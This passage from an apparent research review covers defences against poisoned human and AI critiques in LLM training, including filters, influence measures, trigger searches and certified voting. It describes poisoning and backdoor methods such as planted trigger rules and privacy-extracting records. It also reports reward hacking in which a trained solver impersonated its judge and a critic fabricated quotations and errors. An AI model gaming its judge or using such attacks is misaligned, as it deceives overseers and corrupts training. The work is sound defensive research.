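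*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to preference labels. It estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together, then uses the reliability scores to weight the labels in training. This requires knowing who gave each label. HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, has no annotator identifiers, so the researchers used each annotation's position as a stand-in, which they warn may add noise.

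### Three paragraphs have no majority

Critiques cannot be counted like labels, because an annotator who leaves out a complaint has not necessarily rejected it. Of the three people who criticised HelpSteer3's "Tourism marriage" answer, one complained that its fourth point was too generic. The other two did not mention this, and they may have disagreed or not thought about it.

HelpSteer3's quality control avoids this difficulty by comparing the grades that open each critique. Wang and colleagues kept the three critiques whose grades agreed most. They had noticed that when one annotator found an answer slightly helpful and four found it perfectly helpful, the annotator who gave the lower grade was usually mistaken. They also dropped samples in which even the closest three grades were far apart.

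This rule catches annotators who misread the task, but it does not test their reasons. It passes an annotator who gives the expected grade and adds a false claim, and it may reject an honest annotator who alone notices a dangerous error and marks the answer down for it. If three of an answer's five annotators collude on a grade, the rule can keep their critiques and discard the two honest ones.

Splitting critiques into small claims makes some voting possible. For *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues had a language model extract 1.2 million yes-or-no principles from HelpSteer3's critiques and quote the passage that supported each one. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar one. They matched synonyms such as "accuracy" and "correctness" by using a model to turn phrases into lists of numbers and measuring how close the lists were. About 100,000 principles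 (8%) remained. Three volunteers checked 126 samples, and by majority vote 88.9% of the principles matched the critique.

This rule will remove most claims that only one annotator makes, whether the claim is a lie or something true that the others missed. It also removes specific claims, since more than half of the surviving principles are single words such as "clarity". "The Harbour closed last year" could survive only as something like "accuracy of information: no". The published rule compares the principles' wording and does not mention their yes-or-no answers, so if all three annotators comment on accuracy, one false "no" might survive beside two honest "yes" answers. But a developer could then take a majority vote.

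Matching more detailed claims is hard even for experts. In a pilot for *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), five AI researchers linked criticisms in peer reviews to the specific claims in the papers that those criticisms disputed. Their agreement was 28.5 on a scale where 100 means identical choices. The pilot covered just five reviews, but if experts cannot agree on which claim a critique disputes, a count of how many critics dispute a given claim will be unreliable.

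Critiques can also be aligned by their location in the answer. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) has several AI critics mark the false tokens and averages their marks for each token. It can also give less weight to critics that did badly on examples with known errors. If only one of three equally weighted critics falsely marked a hotel's name as an error, the name would score one third. This method works for errors in particular words but not for omissions, which have no token to mark.

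People could also vote on whole critiques. In Community Notes, a similar system, users of the social network X write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) measures resistance to manipulation by how much a note's estimated quality changes when some raters vote strategically. It has no ground truth, so a stable estimate could still be wrong. Voting on critiques in training data would give developers a set of labels for each critique, which they could use for latent class analysis or to score the raters. However, several people would have to read and check every critique.

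### Editors and several critiques at once

When one person writes a critique and another makes the edit, the editor can catch a false critique. HelpSteer3 used separate groups of annotators for critiques and edits, so an editor who knew the Harbour was open could have ignored a complaint that it had closed. But Wang and colleagues treated edits based on the editor's own opinion as bad. They sent such tasks back until the edits followed the critiques, then used pairs of good and bad edits to train a reward model. They had a good reason, because many early editors had ignored useful critiques. However, this system rewards edits for following the critique and removes the editor's independent check. Developers could instead let editors reject a critique if they give a reason.

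Showing the editing model several critiques at once might help it notice contradictions. HelpSteer3's editing model usually received two or three. But Wang and colleagues removed any critique that the human editor seemed to have ignored, so that the model would learn "to apply every piece of feedback". This turns redundancy against the developer. If 10% of critiques contain a planted claim, the chance that at least one of three does is

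$$1-0.9^3=27.1\%$$

A majority vote on each claim would reduce the rate from 10% to 2.8%, while a model that follows every critique would raise it to 27%. Extra critiques make it less likely that all the critics will miss something, but more likely that at least one will make something up.

When Wang and colleagues scaled the system up, they also ranked AI-written critiques by counting words such as "however" and "lack". Raising the number of useful critiques from 2 to 16 improved answers, lifting the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. But the ranking measures how critical a critique sounds and would favour a fluent false complaint over accurate praise.

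None of these studies mixed false critiques with honest ones to see how many of the false ones survived. Recent tests with dishonest annotators still combine ratings rather than written critiques. *STABLEVAL* (2026), for example, compares ways to combine ratings as the share of adversarial annotators rises from 0% to 40%.

### Setting a critic against another model

An opponent with a reason to find mistakes may expose what a passive reader misses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging without access to the correct answers. When the solver trained alone, it learned to fool the judge, and 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

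In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short argument against each solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. It then stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it fell. This stability is more useful than the higher peak because a developer who has no answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

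The critic itself was less reliably honest. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, so the researchers set limits of 50 to 150 words. The prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge doubted them, and it learned to nitpick.

The weaknesses were clearer when Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning step by step. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Adding a third turn, in which the solver replied to the critique, made the judge pay attention to the mathematics again and restored most of the lost accuracy. This reply is the closest the experiment comes to having one critic check another, and the result suggests that critiques need to be challenged as much as solutions do. When the researchers instructed both players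 to mislead this weaker judge, the critic fabricated arithmetic errors and training did not correct this behavior, although the solver's accuracy still improved.

The critic's reward came from the judge, so nothing in training discouraged lies that the judge believed. The benefits may also not carry over to human critiques. In preliminary runs, an outside critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic, and paid annotators do not learn alongside the solver either. Judging who is right is also much harder with advice or opinions than in maths, where a judge can often work it out.

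### Guarantees under an attack budget

Mathematical guarantees bound how much the trained model can change if an attacker corrupts at most $K$ items, whatever method the attacker uses.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* gives such a guarantee for DPO. In the simple type of model it analyses, the most that a flipped label can do to the gradient is known before training:

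$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert\psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)\rVert$$

where $\psi$ lists the features of an answer. The score $s_i$ is the same whichever answer the label favours, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. The defence removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. The flips that remain can shift the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$, where $N$ is the original number of pairs and $\delta$ the highest score left. Removing honest pairs causes a further shift, which the researchers also bound.

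They tested the defence on 160,000 preference pairs with 30% of the labels flipped. When the attacker had flipped the highest-scoring pairs, the defence cut the divergence between the model and a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. It helped much less against an attacker aiming for a particular policy. With an added penalty for drifting from the starting model, the divergence fell only from 0.130 to 0.118. When the attacker can flip only a few labels, the loss of honest data can do more harm than the attack. The developer must also know an upper limit on the number of flips, and the proof does not cover large language models.

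*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) and *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) also give guarantees for corrupted labels. For training that collects labels as it goes, Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* that a defence works if the attacker can falsify at most $C$ comparisons of each item. They add that no algorithm can withstand an attacker with no such limit. In a simulated grid of 121 squares, the model with their defence chose the best move as often under attack as without one. But with the settings they give, their formula requires about 8 trillion comparisons of each move, of which the attacker could falsify about 5 million.

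The DPO guarantee does not extend to critiques because it relies on a label being corruptible in only one way. A critique can contain any text, so the two answers do not determine its worst effect. Capping each token's advantage, as OpenClaw-RL does, would at least limit how strongly one critique can influence training, but nobody appears to have derived a guarantee from this.

One kind of guarantee covers text because it makes no assumption about what the corrupted items contain. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes a method in which developers divide the training data into separate parts and train one model on each. The models then vote on every token of an answer. One corrupted item can affect only one model, however cleverly the attacker wrote it.

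Suppose 100 models vote on the next word of a hotel recommendation, and 70 choose "Harbour", 20 choose "Station" and 2 choose "Grand". An attacker would need to corrupt at least 25 items to replace "Harbour" with another word, and at least 34 to make the answer "Grand". Ghitu and Wicker distinguish these two guarantees because an attacker usually wants a particular harmful answer, which is harder to produce than any change at all.

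In their backdoor experiments, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. In one setting, they could guarantee that nine corrupted items would not produce a chosen harmful output in more than 90% of cases, over 20 or more tokens. The guarantees were weaker for DPO than for fine-tuning on example answers. The main drawback is that every model must run for every token, which makes answers slow and expensive.

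Developers would have to solve two problems to apply this to critiques. An average HelpSteer3 annotator wrote a few dozen critiques, more than the nine items in that guarantee. Putting all of each annotator's work in a single part of the data would solve this, since a dishonest annotator could then corrupt only one model. The budget would then count accounts instead of critiques, but a team with forty rented accounts could still corrupt up to forty models.

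The other problem is that critiques often pass through shared models. NVIDIA trained a single model to imitate all of HelpSteer3's critiques. If that model wrote the feedback for every part of the data, one false critique could influence all the voters. To preserve the guarantee, each part would need its own critic and its own editing model, trained only on that part's critiques.

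## Tests of text filters, anomaly detection and audits of the trained model

Developers can compare annotators only when several people judge the same answer, and usually only the user judges an answer in a chat. Developers can instead examine each critique on its own, measure its effect during training and test the finished model. Researchers have tried most of these checks on other kinds of poisoned data, such as web passages, preference pairs and lists of numbers, but hardly ever on critiques.

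### Filters for odd wording

The simplest text filter measures perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a very high perplexity, so this filter should catch the crudest spam that contributors sent to Scale AI.

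*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses perplexity to look for poisoned passages in databases that chatbots search. A developer scores a set of clean texts and flags any new text that scores above, say, 99% of them, which wrongly flags about 1% of clean texts. One of the scores compares two parts of a passage and can miss a passage in which both parts are strange.

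Passages that are fluent and well formed but false are a bigger problem. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines some that a language model wrote for such a database. Perplexity screening did worse than chance at finding them, so they tended to look more normal than the genuine text. Removing exact duplicates did not help either, because the model had worded every passage differently.

A perplexity filter might even remove honest critiques more often than a saboteur's. HelpSteer3's annotators came from more than 80 countries and wrote in English, so many honest critiques probably contain unusual phrasing. A false critique pasted in from a chatbot would read more smoothly.

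Another approach is to mark where each piece of text came from. Zhao and colleagues, whose simulated attackers typed fake scores into their queries, put tags around every query so that the optimizer could distinguish it from real feedback. With the tags, the share of harmful requests answered rose by 7 percentage points under attack instead of 23, and the helpfulness score did not fall. Tags work here because the fake scores are inside queries, but they would not help against a false critique submitted as feedback.

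### Outliers among texts

Many detectors turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and flag texts whose embeddings are far from the rest. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested data filters on conversations that users contribute for fine-tuning. Their attacker tried to make the fine-tuned model reveal other users' questions. Each poisoned record paired a request for a question on some topic with a question on that topic, which taught the model to produce questions on demand. Fifty poisoned examples let the attacker recover 8.84% of other users' questions almost word for word from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, up from 2.38%.

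In their standard set-up, 100 of 5,140 records were poisoned. The best detector, an outlier method called CVDD, had an F1 score of only 0.378. This score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged records that are really poisoned, with recall $R$, the share of poisoned records that the detector flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If precision and recall were equal, the detector would catch 38 of 100 poisoned records and wrongly flag 62 clean ones. These poisoned records had a recognisable form. False critiques look like other critiques, so they should be harder to find.

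Pathmanathan and colleagues used methods from research on image classifiers to try to detect the DPO pairs they had poisoned. These methods need a trial training run because they examine how the model responds to each item.

| Method | What it flags | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Items furthest along the direction in which the embeddings vary most | Poisoned and clean pairs did not separate |
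| Gradient clusters | Small groups of items that push the weights in an unusual direction | Clusters made up mostly of poisoned pairs held only one to five items |
| High loss | The 10% of items that the model fits worst | Missed most poisoned pairs |
| Low loss | The items that the model fits best | Found about 60% of poisoned pairs the attacker had chosen by DPO score, but few of those chosen in other ways |

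The researchers poisoned 5% of the data, or about 2,100 pairs. If the low-loss filter removed 60% of them, about 850 would remain, or 2% of the original dataset. The same kind of attack had made Llama 2 noticeably harmful with 0.5% of the data poisoned, so the filter would probably not have stopped this one.

The filter could still force an attacker who wants to avoid detection to poison more pairs. It missed poisoned pairs that the attacker chose at random, but random poisoning needed about eight times as many pairs to do similar damage.

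All of these poisoned pairs had the same trigger at the end of the prompt, so a search for repeated phrases might have found it more easily than any of the four methods. Such a search might not help against an annotator who slants critiques whenever a well-known company comes up, because that annotator adds no trigger phrase.

### When a critique contradicts its score

A written critique often comes with a score, and a contradiction between the two is a sign that something went wrong. The best-known case involves UltraFeedback, which *Helpful or Safe?* describes as a widely used open preference dataset. An AI model wrote its critiques and assigned its scores. In 2023, the data company Argilla sorted the examples by score, read some of the highest-scoring ones, and found answers with highly negative critiques and the maximum overall score of 10.

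Argilla identified hundreds of such cases and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. The user dvilasuero specified in an edit to the company's model page that most, but not all, of the mismatched scores were 10s. Argilla reported the problem to the dataset's makers as a bug, and nothing suggests sabotage.

While the dataset was under repair, Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of UltraFeedback's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. This changed the preferred answer in about half the pairs. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so the faulty scores were too few to explain most of that change. The two scoring methods must often have disagreed even where there was no bug.

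Argilla then trained a model called Notus on the new preferences. Notus differed from Zephyr, an earlier model trained on the overall scores, only in its preference data. On AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, Notus won 91.42% of comparisons and Zephyr won 90.60%. On another test, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34. A developer who looked only at these results would not have suspected that some of Zephyr's training data rewarded terrible answers.

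A language model can easily automate this check by reading each critique, predicting the score that should go with it and flagging large gaps between the predicted and recorded scores. This should catch slips, software errors and saboteurs who reverse a score but leave an honest critique in place. It won't catch an annotator who writes a dishonest critique and gives it a matching score. Zhao and colleagues suggest a related check, in which developers score answers with several independent measures and investigate large disagreements, but they did not test it.

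### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Even a detector much better than those above would flag mostly honest critiques when poisoned ones are rare. If 1,000 out of 1,000,000 critiques are poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of the poisoned critiques and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 900 poisoned critiques and 9,990 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
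| Poisoned | 900 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,890 flagged critiques, 900 are poisoned, or about one in twelve. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged critique would need about 900 hours. If Furukawa and Oprea's best detector had equal precision and recall in their tests and kept the same error rates on this dataset, it would catch 378 poisoned critiques and wrongly flag about 12,300 honest ones, so about 3% of the critiques it flagged would be poisoned.

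Developers could skip the review and delete everything the detector flags, which would remove just 1% of the honest data. That loss is more serious if the false alarms fall mostly on particular people, such as annotators who write unusual English or the only one who noticed a dangerous error. The attack might also survive, because 100 poisoned critiques would remain. That is fewer than the 250 documents that worked in pretraining, but nobody has established how many poisoned critiques an attack needs.

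Grouping the alarms by annotator makes saboteurs much easier to identify. If every annotator wrote 40 critiques and 25 saboteurs wrote all the poisoned ones, the detector would flag an average of 36 critiques from each saboteur and 0.4 from each honest annotator. The developer could then investigate everyone with at least five flags, a group that would almost certainly include all 25 saboteurs and only about one of the 24,975 honest annotators.

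That calculation assumes that false alarms are random and that saboteurs lie in every critique. But one honest person with an unusual writing style could collect dozens of flags. A saboteur who lied in only two of 40 critiques would average about two flags and usually stay below the threshold.

### Measuring how far a critique moves the model

Since reviewers can read only a small share of the critiques, it makes sense to start with those that would change the model most. Self-distillation makes this easy to measure, because it already computes an advantage $A_i$ for each token of the answer. A developer can add up their sizes:

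$$M=\sum_i |A_i|$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated replies had almost no effect, so a reviewer could ignore most of them. The reviewer could start with replies like the false complaint about the Harbour hotel, in which the hotel's name alone contributes 2.30 to $M$.

But a true report that the hotel had closed would produce the same score, so the score shows where a lie would do damage but cannot identify the lie. Adding up the advantages for one word over many conversations may be more useful. If fifty replies all lower the probability of "Harbour", there may be a coordinated campaign, or the hotel may really have closed, which developers could check by phoning it. No published test appears to have used advantages in this way.

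Other training methods require influence estimates, which approximate how much one training item changes the model's performance on a chosen question. If $L(c)$ is the training loss on a critique and $L(t)$ the loss on a test question, one small training step of size $\eta$ on the critique changes $L(t)$ by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(t)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(c)$$

These gradients have billions of entries in a large model. Pathmanathan and colleagues, who used gradients to choose which pairs to poison, made them smaller by training small add-on matrices and randomly compressing the gradients of those matrices. The compressed gradients worked as well as the uncompressed ones. A developer could save computation in the same way.

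*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defense for models that write summaries. The method first finds the training examples that are highly influential. Good examples can be influential too, so the method then tests the selected examples for harmful content, sentiment that differs from the source document's, and facts that the document does not support. It uses clean validation data to set how strict the factual test is.

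A summary comes with a document that contains the relevant facts, but a critique may depend on facts found nowhere in the conversation, such as whether a hotel was open. The same kind of test could not check those facts, though it could expose a critic who invents quotations from an answer, as the critics in Google DeepMind's debate experiment did.

Influence estimates also depend on the choice of test questions. If none of them is about hotels in the Harbour's town, a false complaint about the Harbour may appear to have no influence.

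### Clean validation and the carrier effect

Developers usually reject changes that lower the model's score on a set of validation questions. The set has to come from trusted people, because poisoned validation questions helped the planted rule get accepted in Koh and colleagues' skill-poisoning experiment.

Even clean questions can let a planted rule through if it shares a bundle with a useful edit, which Koh and colleagues call the carrier effect. If $S$ is the validation score, $P$ the existing written advice, $B$ the planted rule and $C$ the useful edit, the system accepts the bundle when

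$$S(P+B+C)>S(P)$$

The useful edit alone can satisfy this condition. Edits from an actual round of optimisation had a similar but smaller effect, raising the average score from about 0.19 to 0.23 and the acceptance rate from five to nine out of ten evaluations.

The natural remedy is to test the bundle again with each edit left out. The relevant comparison for the planted rule is

$$S(P+B+C)-S(P+C)$$

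and an edit that contributes nothing would have to go. Koh and colleagues suggest this defence but did not test it. It would need many repeated evaluations, because the scores are noisy and even unchanged advice sometimes passed by luck. It would also remove honest advice about rare situations that the validation questions do not cover.

Developers who train on revised answers could use the same idea by having the model make a separate revision for each complaint. If a critique contained three sound complaints and a false one, they could reject only the revision based on the false complaint, provided they had a judge who could identify it.

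A falling score during training can also be a warning. Zhao and colleagues found an average helpfulness score of 0.57 under the fake-score attack, versus 0.61 without it. But when harmful queries with fake scores made up only 10% of the data, the average was 0.60. The mix of queries also differed in that run, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a more realistic attack lowers the score much less.

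### Searching for triggers

After training, a developer can try many possible triggers and look for sudden changes in the model's behaviour. How close a guess must be to the real trigger depends on the wording of the rule the model learned. In the quiz runs by Koh and colleagues, a close but inexact guess would have revealed the rule that covered every ZEPHYR tag, but almost never the nearly literal rule. The tag "[ORION-22]", which has the same format but a different word, did not work in any run.

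The training data is a good place to look for possible triggers. A strange tag on 30% of the prompts is easy to find, but a company's name doesn't look suspicious. To check for bias about a company, developers could ask the same question about several companies and compare the answers.

Random testing can easily miss a planted opinion that affects few questions. If the opinion affects one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random questions has about a 10% chance of including an affected question.

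Audits can also produce false alarms. In an early test on spreadsheets, the model seemed to show the planted behaviour, but it had found the attacker's target phrase in files left over from the experiment. The behaviour disappeared when Koh and colleagues blocked access to those files.

### Deleting a planted rule

When a system stores what it has learned as readable text, someone who finds a bad rule can delete it. Koh and colleagues did this in several finished skills and tested them on the same tasks before and after:

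| Planted phrase | Tagged tasks with the phrase, before | After deletion | Ordinary tasks correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZEPHYR VERIFIED | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 174 and 174 of 200 |
| ORCHID-729 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 178 and 178 of 200 |
| COBALT VERIFIED | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 28 and 31 of 40 |

Deletion removed the backdoor completely, with no sign of damage to ordinary performance. The skills from the three main quiz runs were 629 to 1,562 words long, so a person could read one in a few minutes.

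However, the reader would have to recognise the rule. One skill presented it under the heading "Verification Protocol", which an employee might take for company policy. In two of the three runs, the rule was in a protected section that the system's own Analyst may not edit, so later rounds of criticism would not have removed it. One skill also contained a separate, more general instruction to obey any marker that prescribes an output, which would have remained if someone had deleted only the obvious rule.

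Ordinary training on critiques stores what the model learns in its weights, so developers cannot remove it by deleting text. They can train the model again on corrected data, but they first need to know what to correct.

### Putting hidden traits into words

Reading the training data cannot reveal a trait that leaves no readable sign in it. Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method that describes such a trait in ordinary language. They keep the model's weights fixed and look for the system prompt that makes the training data most probable. The method relies on their proof that, of all possible system prompts, the one that produced the data fits it best.

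Searching directly for words is difficult, so SALVE begins with a soft prompt, 128 adjustable lists of numbers that replace the words of the system prompt. Once these fit the data, the researchers ask the model to repeat its system prompt, and the model translates the numbers into text. It often gives a bland answer such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. At each step it generates 64 possible continuations, measures how well each fits 256 training examples and keeps the best four.

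Hu and colleagues first tested SALVE on number lists from models with a hidden preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Of the 20 prompts it recovered, 18 named the right animal. An earlier method called LARGO did so in 7 of 20 attempts, and seven other methods never succeeded. In one of those seven, GPT-5.4-mini read examples of the data and proposed prompts, but its prompts were generic. When the researchers gave the model SALVE's prompts, it named the animal as its favourite 88% of the time.

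SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had not changed the student model, so a positive result does not prove that training on the data would do harm. When the researchers diluted the lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at roughly the point where training began to affect the student.

The method was much less reliable when the researchers steered the teacher's internal activations instead of giving it a prompt. In about a third of those runs, SALVE found a prompt that named the animal but selected another that fitted the data better. A sentence may be unable to capture every effect that a change inside a model has on its output.

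The test closest to human feedback used 25,000 real preference pairs, which the researchers had selected from 740,000 to promote either flattery or malice. They ran SALVE three times on each of five models. An AI auditor then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training on the data would change the model. For almost every model, the auditor guessed the right trait most of the time on at least one run. On randomly selected pairs, it almost never guessed either trait.

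SALVE's results varied between runs, so a developer who ran it only once on the flattery data could easily miss the trait. One recovered prompt contained a promise to compliment people and an unrelated remark about carbohydrates, and the auditor still identified the trait every time. A prompt from a Llama model contained only an offer of the best movie to a friend, and the auditor was right in one attempt out of ten. A prompt from a Qwen model was a request for a playful tone and plenty of punctuation, and the auditor never guessed flattery.

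Nobody appears to have tried SALVE on critiques. It would probably work better on critiques from an AI critic that writes thousands of them than on those from a human annotator who writes a few dozen, since the animal datasets contained 10,000 examples each. SALVE also recovers a prompt that describes the dataset as a whole. That prompt would most likely omit a single false claim about a hotel, because the claim would hardly affect how well the prompt fits.

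### Provenance and retraining

If developers suspect an annotator, they can retrain the model without that person's critiques and see whether the unwanted behaviour disappears. Training runs can differ by chance, so a convincing test needs several runs with the critiques and several without, which is expensive for a large model. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantees rely on dividing the training data among models that vote. If all of one annotator's work were in the same part, the developer would have to retrain only one of those models, which would cost less.

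Any such test depends on the provenance record. If other models have learned from a critique, the record must link it to those models, their outputs and any model trained on those outputs, as well as to the annotator. To remove one person's influence from a model built on HelpSteer3, a developer might have to retrain the model that imitates critiques, retrain the editing model if its data included that person's critiques, regenerate the improved answers and train the final model on them.

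Deleting the original item does not undo what a system has already learned from it. Koh and colleagues cite an attack called SkillJack, in which poisoned experiences became written skills that still worked after the source records were deleted. One promising defence they list is to record where each edit came from, but its security and cost remain untested.

UltraFeedback shows why it is useful to keep the original material. Argilla could find the faulty scores because the dataset still contained the critiques, and could build new preferences because it also contained the separate ratings. Outsiders could have done neither if the makers had published only the final preferences.

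The trade in rented accounts makes provenance records less useful, but a developer can still use them to remove everything that came from a suspicious account, even if the name on it is false. The developer cannot tell from these records whether the same person also wrote through many other accounts.

### Carelessness, crude sabotage and plausible lies

The checks differ most in how they deal with an attacker who writes well and lies selectively. Few of the entries below are based on tests with critiques, so most are inferences from similar kinds of data.

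| Check | Carelessness | Crude sabotage | Fluent, plausible lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Catches garbled text, not wrong facts | Catches gibberish | Fails |
| Outlier detection | May catch off-topic text | May catch repeated or unusual text | Mostly fails |
| Critique–score comparison | Catches slips and software errors | Catches reversed scores | Fails if critique and score agree |
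| Size of effect on the model | Shows which irrelevant replies are harmless | Directs reviewers to strong attacks | Directs reviewers to strong lies but cannot identify them as false |
| Clean validation | Catches errors that lower general quality | Catches broad damage | Misses claims that no question covers |
| Retraining without one annotator | Can confirm a suspected cause | Can confirm a suspected cause | Can confirm a suspected cause |

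For plausible lies, someone has to check whether the critiques are true, and this is practical only for a sample. Checking three of an annotator's 40 critiques would expose a person who lied in all of them, as long as the reviewer recognised the lies. If the annotator had lied in only two, the chance that the sample included either lie would be

$$1-\frac{38\cdot37\cdot36}{40\cdot39\cdot38}\approx 15\%$$

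Reviewers could improve these odds by choosing the critiques that change the model most instead of choosing at random. An honest correction of a serious mistake would also rank high, so reviewers would still have to check whether each critique was right.
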